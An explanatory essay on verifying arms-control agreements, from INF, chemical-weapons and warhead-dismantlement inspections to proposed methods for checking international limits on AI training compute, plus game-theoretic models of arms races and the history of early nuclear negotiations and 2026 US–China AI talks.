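A quota of visits leaves long gaps between inspections. To close these gaps at the most important sites, the INF Treaty let each side permanently station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans were stationed at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Inspectors did not need to see the production line, because every finished missile had to pass through the gate, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

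Votkinsk still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and part of it closely resembled part of a banned one. American inspectors were therefore allowed to X-ray canisters leaving the plant, but only enough to tell the two missiles apart. They inevitably learned how many permitted missiles the plant produced. They would have learned nothing about a secret plant elsewhere, so this method works only when other evidence makes a second plant unlikely.

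### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows much more intrusive visits. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member state, including a military base or a private factory. The host can restrict what inspectors see, a practice called managed access. It may cover equipment, switch off computers, remove documents, limit sample analysis to chemicals relevant to the treaty, and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. If it refuses access to something, it must try to show in another way that nothing forbidden is there.

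Restrictions like these also help a government that is cheating. If the evidence is in one room out of 40 and inspectors may choose ten, they have a 25% chance of picking the right one. The host can also delay entry to the site for more than four days after the inspectors arrive in the country, although the inspectors can check vehicles that leave in the meantime. But chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove completely. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government determined to hide something.

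### Comparing warheads without revealing them

Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to know that the object in front of them was a real warhead and not a dummy, but a detailed measurement would reveal its design. One solution is to put the measuring equipment behind an "information barrier", a computer that shows only a green or red light. The host then has to trust that the computer does not store the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that the host has not rigged the light.

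In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. They borrowed the cryptographic idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their method compares a warhead with a template, which is another warhead that both sides accept as real.

Suppose a beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a detector with three positions. More neutrons get through where the object is thin. The host knows how many to expect at each position and secretly preloads the detector with enough marks to bring each total to 100.

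| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks loaded in advance | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Neutrons through a real warhead | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| **Total the inspector reads** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Neutrons through a dummy | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| **Total the inspector reads** | **100** | **120** | **100** |

If the object is real, every reading is 100. Inspectors already knew that a match would give this result, so they learn nothing about the design from the readings.

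The host could try to cheat by loading a detector to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares two detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the template and which on the object under test. A detector loaded for the dummy gives the wrong totals if it is used on the template, so a cheating host has a one-in-two chance of passing. If they do the test ten times, with new detectors each time, the chance falls to one in 1,024. The probability that the objects are identical also depends on how likely the host was to cheat, so *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, is wrong to say that one match means a 50% probability that they are identical.

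Neutron counts vary randomly, and this variation could reveal information about the object. If the host always loaded exactly 70 marks at the first position and 30 at the second, the total at the second would vary more from test to test, and the inspector could infer that more neutrons were getting through there. So the host has to vary the loaded marks in the same random way. Each total then behaves like an ordinary neutron count that averages 100, whatever the object's shape. The random variation also limits how small a difference the test can detect. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10%, and a count of 10,000 by about 1%, so detecting a subtle dummy takes a longer measurement.

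*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working version that distinguished between different arrangements of metal cubes. Its detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested another technique on stand-ins for real and fake warheads. It is sensitive to isotopes, so it could detect a dummy with the right shape but the wrong kind of uranium or plutonium. These experiments show that the physics works, but neither used a real warhead.

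Two problems remain even if the measurements are perfect. A match proves only that an object is the same as the template, so inspectors must be sure the template is genuine, perhaps by choosing it themselves from a missile on active duty. The design also stays secret only if the test succeeds. If somebody places a real warhead slightly out of line, the totals will differ from 100 and reveal something about its shape.

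Cryptography can also protect lists of warheads. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. A state could give its rival hashes of its warhead records and reveal individual records when challenged, so the rival could check that those records hadn't been changed. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines this with zero-knowledge proofs so that a state can show it is complying without disclosing sensitive details of where and how it keeps its warheads. The system exists as prototype software and a simulation. It can't show that the list is complete, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared warheads.

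### Checking limits on AI training

Limits on large AI training runs raise the same problems. Most proposals limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses such a limit as a proxy for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a dangerous system directly. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors need to know how the chips are used as well as where they are.

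Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into confirming that declared work is what the operator says it is and ruling out undeclared work, whether at known or hidden data centres. They think states could eventually do both with six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They also say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examine five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

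| Method | What it observes | What else it may reveal | Most advanced test by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and company records | Who owns chips | How fast a country's computing is growing | Researchers use it on public records |
| Satellites | Buildings and cooling equipment | Little that a rival could not already see | Researchers use it on real sites |
| Power meter for a whole site | The rhythm of power use | When the site is busy | Simulation |
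| Current probe on a chip | Fast changes in current | More about the kind of work | One chip running a small model |
| Hashes of network traffic | Data entering and leaving | The amount of traffic | Design, with a pilot under way |
| Reports signed by chips | The software a chip runs | Depends on what the report includes | Commercial feature, not built for treaties |

#### Finding the chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines they depend on, so states could track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten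 expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find a big data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The test was very small, and nobody was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

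People may notice violations that satellites miss. If each of 50 employees at a secret site had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten employees, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

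#### Measuring power

A power meter may show whether the chips at a site the verifier knows about are training a model. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Ordinary use of a finished model doesn't produce this regular pattern. The verifier can attach its own meter to the supply cable, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's equipment.

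Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated detecting training runs from a datacentre's power use. Their method detected at least 96% of runs that made no attempt to hide, with a 1% rate of false alarms. Of the eight ways of hiding they tried, the most effective was to vary greatly how much work the chips did in each cycle, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small tests, this way of hiding also roughly doubled to quadrupled the computing needed to reach the same result.

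If these rates held for real sites, detection would be more than good enough for many of the agreements discussed earlier. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so running it daily at 100 compliant sites would produce about three false alarms a month. But the figures come from a model of a data centre, and other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm.

Measurements on real hardware are more limited. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained the detection software only on permitted work, so it would flag anything unfamiliar. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among ordinary use, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that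 rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to monitor a sample of chips or look for alarms on many chips at once.

The weak point is the sample of permitted work, because the verifier has to record it on the operator's chips. Kimpson found that when about a minute and a half of training was slipped into the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm level, the software completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still flagged undisguised training, so a test using only that would not have exposed the problem. The experiment used a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the detector.

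#### Records that nobody can rewrite

A verifier can tell little from power use about what a model learned or whether the operator described it honestly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre without showing it to the verifier.

1. A device on the network connection calculates a hash of the data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
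2. A simple optical splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever goes to the verifier, so the operator can check that no secrets go with the hashes.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the declared work and reports only whether it matches.

The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.01% are false, the chance is 27%.

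Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to stop an operator from sending the results of secret work out of the building over the network. The device does not prevent the work, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk or installing a hidden transmitter. Repeating the work to check it is also imperfect, because the same AI computation can give slightly different answers each time, and an operator could hide information in the differences.

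Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a single rack of chips, which Amodo is still building. Taps on the much faster links between chips would give direct evidence of the calculations. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about these taps, including whether the light signal stays strong enough after splitting and whether factories could make enough of the equipment.

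Software can already protect secrets during some narrower checks. According to an article in Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic demonstrated how the parties to a check could inspect the code before it ran. This could let an outsider test a model without taking a copy of it, but it would not show whether the developer had a second model elsewhere.

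#### Evidence from the chip itself

A chip can also help prove what software it is running. In hardware attestation, a secret key built into the chip signs a report of that software, and the verifier checks the signature. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, which cloud customers use to protect their data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the existing system did not yet work across many chips at once, as a large training run would require.

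Ansari rated 20 hardware methods by how close they were to use, and found that those a treaty would need most were among the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count operations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. A government that physically controls a chip might also break its protections. It may also suspect that a foreign manufacturer has built in a way to spy on it. Ansari thinks nobody can make tampering impossible, so hardware should aim to make it evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

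One simpler check confirms roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari considers this achievable soon, but it works only for registered chips.

### What a limit on training would miss

How much a hidden site matters depends on where states set the limit on training compute. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training with more than 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

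| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁷, a cheat would need a site large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it, but 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building would be enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴. A strict AI limit therefore needs much better monitoring than a loose one, as Coe and Vaynman also found for nuclear weapons. A cheat could also divide a training run between several small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but Ansari notes that companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

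More efficient training methods could weaken a fixed limit on training computation within a few years. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years, and a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in about five weeks. To keep banning the same capability, states would have to keep lowering the limit into the range where hidden sites are hardest to find. Restricting research into better methods might slow this down, but it would be even harder to verify because inspectors would have to check what researchers were thinking about as well as what their computers were doing.

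Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. They can train it further on a narrower task, use its answers to teach another model, or let it compute for longer before answering. Some of this looks like ordinary use, which power meters should not flag. One of the proposals therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. To enforce rules on computing after training, verifiers would have to examine much more of what developers and their customers do every day, which would sacrifice some of the secrecy these methods are meant to protect.

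## When rivals choose to negotiate

Monitoring is useful only if rivals want an agreement. They are most likely to want one when both believe the race could end in disaster for everyone, neither expects to win a lasting monopoly, the lead is small or uncertain, and each would detect the other's cheating in time to respond. A government that doubts any of these conditions has a reason to keep racing, and the government in the lead usually has more reasons than the one behind.

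### Why a leader may refuse what a laggard wants

On the scale of Armstrong's model, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. Let p be the leader's chance of winning and r the chance that the race ends in disaster. Racing is then worth

$$(1-r)\,[\,1-(1-p)\,e\,]$$

to the leader. Suppose the laggard proposes terms that remove the danger and give each side an even chance of coming first. Those terms are worth 1 − e/2 to both. The table shows how dangerous the leader must think the race is before it prefers them.

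| Leader's chance of winning | Risk needed if e = 1 | Risk needed if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 38% | 17% |
| 95% | 47% | 23% |

The laggard accepts equal terms at any level of risk, because such terms improve both its safety and its odds of winning. A leader that expects to win, and badly wants to, accepts them only if it thinks the race is extremely dangerous.

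An agreement on unequal terms could suit both sides. If e = 1 and the agreement preserved the leader's 80% chance of coming first while removing the danger, both would gain, however small the danger was. A freeze at current levels works roughly this way, which is why leaders tend to propose freezes and laggards tend to reject them. The laggard would have to believe that the leader won't use its position to demand more later, and the leader that the laggard isn't catching up in secret.

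If both sides are optimistic about winning, there can be no division of the chances that both would accept. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, their estimates add up to 120%. With e = 1, no division then satisfies both unless they think the risk of disaster is at least 17%. They may also disagree about the risk, since a leader that trusts its own engineers may see little danger in a race it expects to win.

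A side that can't tell whether it is ahead has the most to gain from equal terms. This makes an early agreement easier to reach than a late one, but a side that later discovers it was ahead has a reason to leave it.

### How talk that binds nobody can stop a race

No court can force a powerful state to keep an arms control treaty. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) therefore treat such a treaty as cheap talk, meaning words that carry no penalty and bind nobody. They ask whether cheap talk can still prevent the arms race Schelling described, in which each side arms because it fears the other.

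In their model each state has its own cost of arming, c, which its rival doesn't know. If neither state arms, both get 0. A state that arms pays c, and also gains g if its rival has held back. A state that holds back while its rival arms loses l, which is larger than any possible cost of arming. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it arms when

$$c \le (1-p)\,g + p\,l.$$

States with costs below g always arm, which can set off the spread of fear described earlier. Let F(c) be the share of states with costs below c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that without talk a race is certain, however small g is, if

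$$F(c) \times l \ge c \quad \text{for every possible } c.$$

The condition means that at each point on the cost scale, there are enough lower-cost states to frighten the next one. It holds if costs are spread evenly. It fails if each state knows the other's cost fairly precisely, so uncertainty drives the race rather than the number of aggressive states.

Now let each state announce, before it chooses, that it is a dove or a hawk. In the equilibrium where talk works, states fall into three groups:

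- The states with the lowest costs, called very tough, say "dove" and then arm.
- The next group, called fairly tough, say "hawk".
- The rest, called normal, say "dove" and hold back if the other side also says it.

If one state says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "hawk", neither arms, because very tough states never say "hawk", and a fairly tough state is willing not to arm if its rival won't either.

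A numerical example shows why each group sticks to its message. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5, l is 6 and g is 0.01. States with costs below 0.42 are then very tough, and those above 0.53 are normal. The table gives the average loss from each plan for one state of each kind.

| State | Says "hawk" | Says "dove" and arms | Says "dove" and hopes to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost 0.1) | 0.098 | **0.091** | 0.506 |
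| Fairly tough (cost 0.47) | **0.460** | 0.461 | 0.514 |
| Normal (cost 3) | 2.94 | 2.99 | **0.57** |

The normal state accepts some risk of exploitation because arming is expensive for it. The very tough state wants to arm against a rival that isn't arming, so it pretends to be peaceful. The fairly tough state cares most about matching its rival, and saying "hawk" lets it do that.

The announcements stop fear from spreading because they remove the fairly tough states from the group that says "dove". That group then contains only very tough states and normal ones, with none in between. The very tough states are too few to frighten the normal ones into arming, given how much arming costs them. In this example, neither side arms about 80% of the time. One side arms alone 15% of the time, which is the risk peaceful states take by trusting the word "dove".

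The result depends heavily on the temptation to arm alone. With the same spread of costs, it changes as follows.

| Gain from arming alone, g | States that always arm | Neither arms, without talk | Neither arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | Never | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | Never | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2% | Never | 55% |
| 1 | 20% | Never | No such equilibrium |

In this example the arrangement breaks down once g exceeds about 0.41. Even below that it is fragile, because the fairly tough state loses almost nothing by claiming to be a dove. Another equilibrium, in which each side ignores what the other says, is always possible.

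Baliga and Sjöström stress that talk is useful only when the rivals probably both prefer mutual restraint. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, when whoever attacks first gains a large advantage, or when the danger comes from faulty warning systems. This limits what the model implies for technology races. If being first brings a decisive advantage, two governments that sincerely say they would rather not race may still both have good reason to race.

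Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the strategies with historical examples. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building battleships. They call this a sincere dove's offer, which failed because Germany answered as a hawk. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to keep it, which makes him an insincere dove. The examples help explain the categories but don't test the model, because historians could tell the two kinds of dove apart only afterwards. The prediction that two self-declared hawks will both hold back is also hard to reconcile with how governments usually respond to threats.

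### Control first or disarmament first

The first attempt to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons began in 1946, when only the United States had them. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a board led by David Lilienthal to design a system of international control. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supplied many of the ideas.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It rejected a simple ban with inspectors because the same uranium plants could serve power stations or bombs, and inspectors would have to judge which use a government intended. Under its plan, any nationally controlled uranium mine or enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, everyone would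 know immediately and have some time to respond.

This was a clever answer to the problem of telling weapons from civilian goods, because banning the ambiguous activities as well as the weapons made cheating easy to recognise. But it required far more access than inspections would have, since the authority would have had to survey the whole Soviet Union for uranium and operate large plants there.

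President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first sign a ban and destroy all existing bombs within three months, then discuss controls.

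Each side wanted the other to take the risky step first. If the United States had destroyed its bombs before any controls existed, it would have had to trust that the Soviet Union was not building its own. If the Soviet Union had accepted controls first, it would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had a monopoly, with no way to force the United States to destroy its bombs.

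Splitting an exchange into small steps can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose a completed agreement is worth 30 to each side, but a side could gain 50 by collecting everything promised and giving nothing in return. Neither side would want to go first. If they divide the exchange into ten equal steps, a side that stops after the other's latest step gains only 5 and gives up the 30. The American plans proceeded in stages, but a nuclear monopoly doesn't divide evenly. Even a few remaining bombs matter a great deal when nobody else has any, and a state can't take back knowledge or maps once it has handed them over.

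#### What each side expected

The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and tested two in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Its leaders disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Groves thought it might take the Soviet Union twenty. The United States could wait for better terms if Groves was right, but if Bush and Conant were right, the monopoly was worth much less and a deal was urgent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

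The Soviet government had less reason to bargain than it appeared to. Its crash programme to build an atomic bomb was well under way, helped by spies, and its first reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946. A few days later, ten of the twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

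In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. If so, taking the steps in a different order would probably not have saved the talks. The conditions for agreement were missing on both sides, because the United States hoped its monopoly would last, the Soviet Union expected to end it, and neither could verify the other's restraint without access that the Soviet Union would not give.

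### The hydrogen bomb

By late 1949, one of those obstacles had weakened. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet nuclear test within days by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific, so the United States could discover a test without inspectors. Both countries now had the atomic bomb but not the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and is perhaps a thousand times more powerful.

Some American scientists and officials urged a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. At the end of October 1949 the eight members present unanimously advised against a crash programme, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They disagreed about what the United States should promise.

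#### An example or a bargain

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought the United States should never build the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that it could kill so many civilians that no military advantage would justify it, and that American restraint would set an example. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.

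The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil in any light but made their restraint conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test such a complicated device, and other countries would very probably detect the test. Here too, atomic bombs would be available for retaliation.

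The majority hoped that the Soviet Union would follow an American example, which it would do only if it preferred mutual restraint. Acheson, by then secretary of state, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. Fermi and Rabi's pledge required less trust because it limited something the other side could observe from outside, as the naval treaties had done with battleships, and because it left the United States free to resume work after a violation.

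Whether detecting a rival's first test would have given a country enough time to respond depends on how long the rival needed to turn a test device into a usable weapon. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, but the device was the size of a building and needed refrigeration equipment. Sixteen months later, in March 1954, the United States first tested a powerful version light enough for an aircraft to carry. If the American programme is a rough guide, a country that detected its rival's first test would have had a year or more before it faced many such weapons, provided the rival had not prepared the next steps in secret.

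A ban on testing would also have needed a clear boundary. The Soviet device of August 1953 used some fusion but was much less powerful than a true hydrogen bomb, and the United States had already tested a slightly more powerful bomb that used no fusion. A rival could have moved gradually towards the forbidden weapon by improving the permitted one.

#### Truman's choice

The Atomic Energy Commission's members voted three to two against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him, and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to a State Department official, R. Gordon Arneson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and decided to go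 ahead when his advisers said yes.

Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, but the case for a pledge not to build it depended on whether the Soviet Union would go ahead if the United States did not, and on how soon Americans would know. Truman never put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Stalin, so there is no Soviet answer to study.

A second chance came in 1952, when a panel of advisers chaired by Oppenheimer suggested that the United States postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and propose to the Soviet Union that neither country test such a weapon. Each side could have verified the agreement on its own by detecting the other's tests. The government went ahead with the test three days before the presidential election.

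Historians disagree about what was lost when the United States did not seek an agreement. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that it should at least have explored one. Holloway doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. The Soviet Union had also begun work on the bomb before Truman made his decision.

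This evidence suggests that a pledge made in Stalin's lifetime would probably not have lasted, but it doesn't settle whether offering one would have been a mistake. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 and still had a full hydrogen bomb at roughly the same time as the Soviet Union. If York is right, the United States could have tried restraint at little risk even if Stalin was certain to refuse. But his argument relies on hindsight. In 1950, Truman's advisers did not know how far the Soviet program had progressed, and the design that eventually worked had not been invented.

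### Technology in exchange for restraint

The agreements proposed in 1946 and 1949 would have required both rivals to give up the same weapon. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was an unequal bargain. It allowed the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them for the time being. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the IAEA. In return, members gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

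President Kennedy warned in 1963 that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that about 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have them. They think civilian nuclear assistance was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine do not have nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how much civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that many of them also relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Ukraine received security assurances as well as reactor fuel when it gave up the weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Critics argue that civilian assistance has spread the means to build bombs. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium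 from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

#### Why sharing can work when payment fails

Stafford and Trager model when a leader and a laggard could make a similar bargain over another technology. Both sides accumulate knowledge through research with uncertain results. Small discoveries bring immediate benefits, some turn out to harm everyone, and whoever first reaches a decisive milestone gains at the other's expense. In every period, the leader can share some of its knowledge, and the laggard can stay out of the race for the milestone.

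The leader cannot solve the problem by paying the laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments, it pulls further ahead while the laggard stays out, until the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race if the leader stops sharing, so each side can still threaten the other.

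The size of the gap determines whether both sides want the bargain. In a simplified example that leaves out disasters, the prize is worth 100 and racing reduces the laggard's payoff by 10. The most the leader can share without giving away how to win is worth 15 to the laggard, and sharing it reduces the leader's payoff by 12.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning | Value of racing to the laggard | Result |
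|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 30 | The laggard prefers to race |
| Medium | 20% | 10 | Both prefer to share |
| Large | 5% | −5 | The laggard stays out, so the leader shares nothing |

With a medium gap, the laggard gets 15 by accepting a deal and 10 by racing. The leader gives up 12 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 100. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If small discoveries bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race as long as the laggard is far enough behind.

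They also find that such bargains don't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. If the leader catches the laggard cheating, the laggard loses a continuing flow of knowledge, which works like the repeated punishment that enforces other agreements. Sharing also keeps the rivals from duplicating research and lets the laggard avoid mistakes the leader has already made.

The bargain requires the leader to have useful knowledge it can share without helping the laggard win. Nuclear technology partly allowed this, since a country can run a power station on imported fuel without being able to enrich uranium itself. Stafford and Trager, who wrote their draft with AI in mind, suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular advances on a schedule. But general improvements in AI tend to help civilian work, military work and further AI research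 at once, so a leader may find little that is both valuable to its rival and safe to share.

### Artificial intelligence in 2026

Some AI companies began calling for restraint in 2026. In July, employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally.

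Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders watch them, which makes restraint easier to verify but doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

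#### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first session in the United States in September. Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

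The two governments described the arrangement in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions only an exchange of views and a communication channel.

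On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

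Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it.

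| Subject | Kind of agreement | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | To talk | Both governments announced it |
| Channel for AI incidents | To notify | Both announced it, but not which incidents count |
| Human involvement in major military operations | To limit how armed forces use AI | Bessent described it, but there is no published text |

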